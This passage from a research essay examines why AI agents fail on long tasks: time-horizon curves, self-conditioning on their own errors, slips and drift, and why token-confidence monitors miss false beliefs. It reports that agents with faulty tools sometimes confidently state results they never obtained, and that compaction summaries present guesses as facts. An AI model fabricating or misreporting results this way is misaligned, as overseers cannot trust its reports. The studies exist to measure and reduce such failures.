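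The six-second estimate is unreliable. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord mildly prefers the Weibull as more plausible before looking at the data, but calls horizons at this level of reliability deeply uncertain. The fall in the hazard rate is more certain, since it also occurs under METR's curve once tasks are long enough.

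Hamilton's estimates of $k$ also barely changed as models improved, although newer models had lower hazard rates at every task length. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. A more human-like $k$ would have explained this, but its estimated $k$ was close to that of other agents. Individual estimates may be too noisy to interpret.

### METR's newest data

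Later measurements have not made the shape much clearer, because the tasks are now too easy for the agents. METR warns on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

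The estimates depend increasingly on the method of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR's task times leave out, and the estimated horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the estimated trend is much more robust than the estimate of any single horizon.

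Distinguishing a Weibull curve from a log-logistic one would take many very short and very long tasks. Very long tasks are scarce, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, a few of which could distort the result if they were broken.

### Self-conditioning

METR's data contain only the outcome of each run. Sinha and colleagues looked at what happens during a run, using a task so simple that they could score every turn. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and reported the running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57. The prompt supplied all the knowledge the task needed, and the words supplied the plan, so any mistakes came from carrying out the plan.

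A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong. One error therefore makes only one turn count as wrong, unless it makes later errors more likely.

The first experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, more than half the runs of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which would not happen if the chance of an error were constant.

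Models handle long inputs less well than short ones, so the growing context alone might have explained the decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any drop since turn 1 had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy did drop, but less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct.

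Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history, including in those three large models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to it. This may be because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a long series of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

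Self-conditioning can only start after the first mistake. Under the constant-rate formula, the first mistake ends the run, so self-conditioning would not affect the horizon. It matters on tasks where an agent could still recover, because it makes further mistakes more likely while the agent tries to do so. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and each mistake already in its context adds another percentage point. Over 100 steps it makes 1.7 mistakes on average, compared with 1 at a constant rate. Over 200 steps it makes 6.3 instead of 2.

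It is much less certain how often this happens in real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined a published set of failed runs annotated with the reason for each failure. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of what they had written before. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning, but warned that judging whether a step was correct on these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better action, in which case it would do the same with a clean history. The percentages therefore estimate how common the pattern is among failures, but they don't establish that errors in the context caused it.

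### Does thinking remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out reasoning before each answer, did not have the problem. These models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The researchers suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn.

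Writing out reasoning did not by itself prevent self-conditioning. Gemma3 models instructed to think step by step still did it when the researchers gave them a history of artificial reasoning that contained errors.

The result for thinking models may depend on a peculiarity of the task. All the words from earlier turns stay in the context, so a model can work out the total without using its previous answers. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. An agent fixing a bug can't ignore its earlier edits, because they are part of the program it is trying to fix.

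Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested something closer to that situation. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two failed solutions to the same problem. They told the models to check each failed solution before writing a new one. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower with the failed solutions than without them. The table gives averages over four sets of contest mathematics problems, 60 problems in all. They chose these problems because strong open models solved them only some of the time.

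| Model | Problem alone | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, although thinking had protected the Qwen3 family in the running-sum task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost two or three points, and on 60 problems some of that could be noise. Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on contest mathematics because of the cost, so we don't know how they would do on the other tasks.

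Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests when the prompt included a warning that the attached solution was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the attempts in which a model had itself correctly judged the solution to be wrong. In those attempts, the Nemotron models recovered most of the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than with no attached solution, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. This comparison makes the models look better than they are, because it includes only the attempts in which the model judged the solution correctly.

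The failed solutions affected the models' steps as well as their answers. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After seeing a wrong solution, models produced trees closer to that solution's tree than the ones they produced from scratch, even when the prompt had labelled the solution as wrong.

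Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a more literal kind of repetition. They wrote a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, repeated it up to ten times, and asked the question again without any correction from the user. Five earlier wrong answers lowered the coding accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 36% on average. On problems about shapes and intersections, earlier wrong answers lowered the three models' accuracy by 37%. Gemini was affected even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking.

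Repeating the wrong answer lowered accuracy further. Across three small open models and six multiple-choice tests, accuracy dropped by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five. Most of the new errors matched the planted answer, which the researchers had chosen at random. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, 75% to 99% of small models' wrong answers matched it after ten repetitions, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. How reliably a model solved a question on its own was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the planted answer.

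The models also became more certain. Nam and colleagues asked the same questions 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 2 when a model spreads its choices evenly over four options and 0 when it always picks the same one. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy fell from 0.58 to 0.09 after two planted answers and to 0.02 after five. If agents respond to their own false claims as these models did to planted answers, the shop agent would become more certain that the missing currency column exists each time it mentioned the column.

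Thinking therefore seems to protect a model when it can do its current step without using its earlier answers. It protects less well when the context contains a failed attempt at what the model is working on, as it usually does when an agent is stuck. The strongest models in these experiments did only slightly worse with one or two bad solutions in context, but nobody has run the same tests on the frontier models of late 2026, or on hundreds of steps of an agent's own work.

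### Removing errors from the context

If wrong text in the context causes later errors, removing it should reduce them. Sinha and colleagues tested a crude version of this with Gemma3-12B on the running-sum task, keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. The method works on this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. It would not help an agent that needs older information, such as why it rejected a design 40 steps ago.

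Asking the models to recheck their previous total at each turn worked less well. Gemma3 improved at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner and its accuracy collapsed. The thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

A more selective approach is to have the model clean up the failed solution first. Cheng and colleagues tried two methods. In revising, the model rewrote the failed solution to improve it. In filtering, it first wrote a general strategy for the problem without access to the failed solution, then kept only the parts of that solution that looked correct and useful. For GPT-OSS-20B on graduate-level science questions, a wrong solution cut accuracy from 47% to 17%. Revising raised it to 33%, and filtering to 44%. On a code-reasoning test, revising restored the model's full accuracy, while filtering recovered less than half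 of the loss. Both methods at least double the computation and rely on the model's judgement of which parts are wrong.

Training can also help. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged an attached solution to be wrong. With a wrong solution in the context, its accuracy on one year's contest problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when no solution was attached. On the next year's problems, it gained only two points. The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions.

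Nam and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning with planted errors. When the context contained earlier wrong answers, these models were 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged over models and tests. The training did not reliably make them better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts. A model that learns to ignore a wrong answer still has only its original ability, which may not be enough to solve the problem.

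In ordinary conversation, models often don't need much of the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared ways of shortening real conversations with four models. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, often gave answers as good as the full history did, with about an eighth of the text. This may not hold for agents, because more than a third of the users' messages made sense on their own, and a late step in a coding task rarely does.

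Removing a mistake from an agent's context still leaves the mistake in the files. The agent then has to work with the edited program, possibly without any record of where the change came from. Summarizing the context can also hide a mistake. A summary of the shop agent's run would very probably include the completed migration, since that looks like one of the run's main achievements, and omit the details that might have made someone suspicious.

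### How the curve can fall while the risk rises

In Hamilton's analysis the risk falls with time, while in Sinha and colleagues' experiment it rises. Both can be right because they measure different things. Hamilton's falling rate comes from comparing success on shorter METR tasks with success on different, longer ones. METR measures task length by the time a person needs, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than that. Each run is recorded only as a pass or a fail, so the data don't show when a run went wrong.

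Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to make the pooled error rate fall. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, whatever their length. On an easy task, the agent has a 0.2% chance of ruining the run at each of the first 20 steps and a 0.4% chance at each later step. On a hard task, the chances are 10% and 20%. The risk per step therefore doubles in every run that gets past step 20. Yet the agent completes 54% of 20-step tasks and 44% of 40-step tasks, while a constant rate fitted to the 20-step tasks would predict 29% for the longer ones. Most hard tasks have already failed by step 20, so the extra steps mainly affect easy tasks, where the risk is still only 0.4% per step.

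Real tasks seem to be mixed in this way. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task near the horizon, all six runs would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

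Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If a system's chance of success depended only on a task's length and the runs were otherwise independent, every run should have had the same outcome in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but this happened in 83%. Something about a task besides its length, or about how a particular system handles it, makes its runs tend to succeed or fail together.

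They also found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. METR's half-hour tasks may just happen to be little harder for AI than its two-minute ones. This is more likely than agents almost never failing between minute 2 and minute 30, which is what the success curve would mean if it showed what happens during runs.

A mixture can even reproduce METR's curve with no change of risk during runs at all. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, so that low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. Averaging over the tasks gives

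$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + t/T}$$

This curve belongs to the log-logistic family that METR fits. It puts the 80% horizon at exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is very close to the ratio between METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes and 59 minutes. The match doesn't prove that the error rate is constant within runs, since other mixtures, including some with rising rates, would give similar curves. But it means that a value of $k$ below 1 is only weak evidence that agents become less likely to make an error as a run continues.

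The same caution applies to the gap between agents and humans. Ord pointed out in the 2025 essay that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, so it would fall more slowly than a constant error rate predicts even if each person's own rate were constant. A $k$ of 0.37 therefore doesn't show that people are better than agents at recovering from their mistakes, though they may well be.

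Measuring the rate within runs would require many runs of the same task and a record of the step at which each one went wrong. Sinha and colleagues could do this for sums because every turn had a known right answer. Most agent tasks have no known right answer at each step, which also limits what a supervisor can conclude from a run's length. In a survival model, a run that has reached step 34 has not yet failed, but the shop agent reaches step 34 after going wrong at step 4.

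## Failures in states that look familiar

Compounding explains why one mistake leads to others, but it doesn't explain the first, which happens before the agent has put any errors of its own into its context or files. Agents also make mistakes on ordinary steps, in contexts much like many they handle well. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes among its examples a run in which a web agent opened an ordinary report page in a shop's software, read the line "126 records found" as the total number of reviews, and answered 126.

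In a drift failure, the agent's earlier actions have led it into a situation that it handles badly. A slip is a mistake in a situation that it usually handles well. A detector that flags states unlike those in training data or successful runs might catch drift, but it would miss a slip because the state is not unusual.

### Right once and right every time

Slips are easiest to study in single questions, where no earlier action can have caused the error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or details of the picture but need the same skill. At least three out of four people solved each original.

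The models answered every question six times, without tools. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%.

If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, only $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%, of families would pass. The actual pass rate is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others, and only these failures are random, in that another try might have succeeded.

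More reasoning can eliminate nearly all of a model's random failures. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. At its low setting, the figures were 97.9% and 90.7%. The extra reasoning made the model more consistent on questions it could already answer, but didn't help it answer any others. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from more reasoning.

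Failing one question was a weak predictor of failing others in the same family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had wrong answers on only one question. Different models often failed the same one, though. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three questions. That variant is hard for models, but its general type doesn't predict the difficulty. Familiarity sometimes causes the error. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the exam had changed a key detail.

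These error rates don't carry over directly to everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. Misread pictures also account for 73% of the wrong answers, and many agents work only with text. One person working alone got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models did, and nobody had to answer the same question 16 times.

### One model, one task, different results

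Agents also vary between attempts at the same task. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which looks more like a lack of ability.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) treated such variation as a natural experiment. It used data from 22 models that had each attempted the tasks in Toolathlon three times. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as calendars and online shops. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. In the mixed pairs, the model could evidently do the task, so comparing its successful and failed runs holds its ability and the task's difficulty fixed.

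For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, counting only runs by other families of models. Call this set $C$, and the set of tools used in a given run $\mathcal{T}$. The run's adherence to the usual path is

$$A = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap C|}{|\mathcal{T} \cup C|}$$

A run that uses all three tools on a list, plus one that is not on it, scores 3/4. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077).

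In one example, GLM-4.6 had to fetch some data, write a file and declare the task done. Its successful run took six steps. In a failed run, it made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page instead of writing the file. It made 32 more calls to tools off the list and never wrote the file.

Lee concludes that random choices gradually push agents off the usual path, causing them to fail. The difference in adherence was undetectable in the first half of the runs, which Lee takes as evidence against a single early mistake as the cause. Calling a tool off the list also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list.

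### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

Lee's comparison rules out weak models and hard tasks as explanations, but others remain. Random sampling affects everything in a run, including how the agent reads a file. A misreading could cause the agent both to wander between tools and to fail, in which case the wandering would be only a symptom. Lee acknowledges that such a hidden cause is possible.

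Failure can also lower adherence. In the GLM-4.6 example, one of the three usual tools declares the task done, so a run that stops before calling it scores 2/3 instead of 1, even if every tool it used was right. The timing fits this explanation. Among runs long enough to measure along the way, most of the difference in adherence appeared in the last quarter, when it grew from 0.015 to 0.039.

The evidence for gradual drift is also weak. The difference was 0.012 at the halfway point and 0.015 at three-quarters. Only the second is statistically significant, and barely, though the two are almost the same size. The measure records only tool names, so it would not detect an early query to the wrong table. Off-list calls would tend to cluster anyway, because an agent that opens a browser usually makes several browser calls in a row. The clustering was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points)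 as in failed ones (24.7).

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model, not from actual restarts, and assumes that the new runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful ones do. An average run in these mixed pairs succeeds about 49% of the time, so simply starting again might achieve only half the gain. Someone monitoring live runs would also not know in advance which tasks have mixed results, or when a run is three-quarters done.

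Lee proposes testing this properly by copying runs at that point, steering one copy of each back towards the usual tools, and comparing the results. Until someone does this, adherence can be treated only as a weak correlate of success that appears late in a run.

### Where runs break

Two other studies looked for the mistakes themselves. Wang and colleagues lengthened short tasks that agents could do by inserting steps or joining tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on tasks involving web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Success rates fell abruptly as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 variants succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three.

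A language model then assigned each failed run to one or more of seven categories. Trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, bad planning and the accumulation of earlier errors made up 72.5% of the failures. The rest were false assumptions, forgotten constraints and limited memory. As a check, two experts labelled 40 runs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with one of the experts was higher, at 0.84, so it may have learned that person's interpretation of the categories.

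*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied individual steps in 2,518 runs, with 1,851 from TerminalBench (command-line tasks), 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench (biological data analysis). A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people marked the first mistake in every run, agreeing on its position with a kappa of 0.73, and a third settled disagreements.

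A language model sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into ten categories and labeled each one as a new error or a result of an earlier one.

| Family | Typical mistake | Share of mistakes | Fresh errors within family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Invalid command, repeated failed action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | Strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | False assumption about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
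| Tools and environment | Wrong guess about what is installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Self-monitoring | Notices trouble but changes nothing | 4.3% | 19% |
| Ending the run | Declares the task done too early | 2.7% | 62% |
| Verification | Tests the wrong thing | 2.6% | 43% |
| Perception | Misreads clear output | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory | Forgets a sub-goal | 1.2% | 74% |
| Output | Answer in the wrong format | 0.9% | 68% |

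A second model's labels agreed moderately well on the families (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the 88 finer categories (0.30), so only the shares for families are informative. Memory is a minor cause of failure here but a prominent one in Wang and colleagues' study. The two sets of shares aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues artificially lengthened their tasks and could give one run several labels.

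Both slips and drift are visible in the step labels. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On the command line, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this increase comes from comparing troubled runs with clean ones, since 55% of these runs contained no wrong step. The rest could come from drift, self-conditioning, or an agent spending several steps on one bad idea. The error rate after correct steps is closer to a rate of slips, though it also includes new errors in runs that had already gone wrong.

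The first mistake often came well after the start of a run. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for a benchmark, the median first mistake came at about step 14 in software engineering, where the median run lasted 23 steps, and at about step 7 on the command line, where it lasted 24. Agents never solved the task in 69.5% of all runs with a mistake. Noticing the mistake barely helped. Software agents went on to succeed in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed it, and command-line agents in 18% if they did and 16% if they didn't.

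In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, but their definition also covers runs like the shop agent's. That agent acted reasonably on a message that said "Migration complete", so its run contains no mistake by this standard. Failed runs rarely looked broken at the end, even when they did contain mistakes. In about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself.

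### What locating the mistake gains

Finding the first mistake is hard even after a run has ended. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to identify the exact step where it occurred. The models succeeded in 7% to 27% of failed software runs and 23% to 32% of failed command-line runs.

The researchers then trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on the labelled steps and used it to pick the best of several finished attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the gain there is seven or eight tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the selector without special training, reached 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

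These gains come from choosing between complete runs based on Scout's estimate of whether each was correct. They depend on the randomness that Lee studied, because a selector can help only when some of an agent's attempts succeed and others fail. The gains don't show that pointing out a mistake during a run would help an agent repair it.

### How much warning a slip can give

Random slips limit how early any predictor can identify runs that will fail. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each of 30 steps, independent of everything before. About 26% of runs will fail. A predictor could be perfectly calibrated to this rate, but before the slip, nothing distinguishes a run that will fail from one that will succeed.

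By step 15, the halfway point, about 54% of the runs that will fail have already slipped. A perfect detector of past slips would rank all of those above the successful runs, but could only guess about the other 46%. Its AUROC would be $0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.5$, or about 0.77. No predictor that uses only the prefix could do better, because the prefix contains no information about later slips. Real runs are more predictable than this to the extent that tasks differ in difficulty and mistakes lead to further mistakes.

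A slip may still be detectable when it happens. If a model gets a step wrong on one try in six, it must have given the alternatives some probability, and a measure of uncertainty might pick that up. But a model that makes the same error on all six tries may have been nearly certain each time, so such a measure could miss it. The doubts that models express in writing are also an uneven guide to failure. When Kelly and colleagues looked at failed questions, Anthropic's models had expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unknown whether hedging predicts failure.

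## Why token-level confidence misses a false belief about the environment

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Token-level confidence is any measure computed from these probabilities. As *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) spells out, the probability of a token depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a command $a$ gives the probability that the model writes that command in context $c$:

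$$\pi(a \mid c) = \prod_i \Pr(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Someone deciding whether to let an agent continue needs a different probability. Let $B$ be the statement about the environment that the command relies on, such as "the currency column exists". The chance that it is true, given everything in the context, is

$$q = \Pr(B \text{ is true} \mid c)$$

Both probabilities depend on the context, but $\pi$ concerns which text comes next and $q$ concerns the environment.

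### The migration in numbers

Suppose 100 runs of the shop agent have identical contexts after step 4, all containing "Migration complete". The column exists in 30 runs, and in the other 70 the database undid the change, so $q$ is 0.3. The model's most likely next command opens a file to add code for the column, and has a probability of 0.98. That probability is the same in all 100 runs because the model reads the same text in each. The chance that the agent writes this command and the column exists is 0.98 × 0.3, or about 29%.

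If the remaining 2% goes to a single alternative, the entropy of the model's choice is about 0.10 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms). The uncertainty about whether the column exists is much larger, at 0.61 nats, because the column is missing in 70 of the 100 runs. The entropy of the model's choice would still be 0.10 if the column existed in 99 of them. A failure predictor based on these token probabilities therefore cannot separate the 70 bad runs from the 30 good ones, and its expected AUROC is 0.5. This remains true at later steps until information from the real database enters the context.

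A model that had learned not to rely on such messages would query the database first, but it might also give that query a probability of 0.98. Uncertainty about the environment can change which command the model generates without lowering its token-level confidence.

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a monitor that compares each token's probability with the model's entropy. By design, such a monitor cannot react to a token the model is confident about, whether the token is right or wrong. On synthetic token streams, it raised an alarm in 42% of the streams where the model was confidently repeating itself and in 63% of the healthy streams.

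### When an agent takes its own actions as evidence

Acting on a belief can also make a model surer of it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained to predict the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing, it picks a box at random and predicts the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is 1/2.

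Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the agent then observes. A model that treats its own action as the expert's computes the first of these, when it should compute the second:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The extra factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is evidence about $\theta$ only if whoever chose the action knew $\theta$. Programmers who write code that uses a database column can usually check that the column exists, so its use in recorded code is good evidence that it does. The shop agent's code is not evidence that a column exists, but a model trained on recorded code may treat it as evidence. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, models became more certain the more often planted answers appeared, which fits this pattern.

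Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model to treat its own actions differently from observations. We do not yet know how far current agents have learned to do this.

### How belief and environment come apart

Silent tool failures put false information into the context in the same form as true information. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The error began when the agent first saw the bad data and accepted it, before it had retried anything or drifted.

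In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured how such data affects entropy. They replayed customer-service tasks from τ²-bench up to a point where the agent looks up an order, changed what the lookup returned, and computed the probabilities Qwen3-8B assigned to 17 possible next actions. The entropy could range from 0 to 2.83 nats, and its median after a correct result was about 0.005.

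A wrong payment identifier hardly changed the entropy, although the correct identifier usually appeared earlier in the context. A false order status raised the entropy from below 0.01 to above 0.5 in two of 46 cases. From the next step on, the median change in entropy was close to zero for every fault tested.

An observation can also become false before the agent acts on it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which is about agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but is not valid on the screen where it is executed. If the screen changes after the model has written its command, entropy cannot reflect the change, because the model has already computed its probabilities. Other observations become outdated over many steps. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test in which the environment changes during the task, lists acting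 on an outdated state as a dominant cause of failure.

In this second case, the context may mention the change and the agent can still miss it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents move files while a background job locked and unlocked them. The job announced which file it had switched but not the new setting, so the agent had to work that out from the history. They selected 75 cases in which the job locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when it answered without written reasoning, and in 10 when its notes were deleted. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. An unhedged note such as "beta.log is unlocked" should keep entropy low unless the model connects it with the later announcement.

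Context compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, can add false claims and remove true ones. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries in summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while using simulated apps. Up to 67.7% of the open to-dos had no support in the tools' outputs or the previous summary, compared with 3.4% of the exact identifiers. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary changed this to an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had.

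In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, the failure came from an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and only four of those entries had support. An unsupported to-do isn't necessarily wrong, since tools rarely report what the agent should do next, and 226 of the 270 runs succeeded. But the summary gives the agent guesses and facts in the same form. This should lower entropy, because questions that the full history left open now appear settled.

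Losing information from the context may also lower entropy. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules given to agents was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If a rule against deleting files is missing, the model may assign a higher probability to a command that deletes one, because nothing in the context forbids it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the shortened context alone.

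Sometimes the agent has not seen the relevant part of the environment. *Aegis* (2025) describes agents that issue commands while mistaken about their current location, and reduces the problem by including the new location in each tool's reply. In such cases, entropy could rise if the model accounts for several possibilities that call for different actions, but it stays low if the model never accounts for the true one.

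*Grounded in Imagination* (2026) compared an agent's stated beliefs with a simulator's hidden state after the agent had seen relevant evidence. On a question with three fixed answers, the agent gave 134 predictions a probability of at least 0.8, and none was wrong. On tasks where it had to guess a rule by proposing its own candidates, 32% to 66% of predictions at that confidence level were wrong.

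### Measuring belief separately from action

If token confidence doesn't measure belief, researchers need another way to find out what an agent believes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on a 9-by-9 grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the agent never lacked information. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. To estimate the agent's beliefs, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recover its position and whether it had the key. For some decisions, they also asked the model questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

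To track the model's confidence in its move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, but its answers about the grid hardly improved. In 45 decisions where the researchers could compare answers from before and after the preferred move settled, accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.0%. The preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions they examined, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer switching between right and wrong.

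Adding one sentence to the reasoning in support of the model's current choice also raised the average probability of that choice from 0.757 to 0.989, although the sentence added no information about the grid.

The agent sometimes acted badly even when its belief was correct. In three cases, it walked into a wall after correctly answering that the way was blocked.

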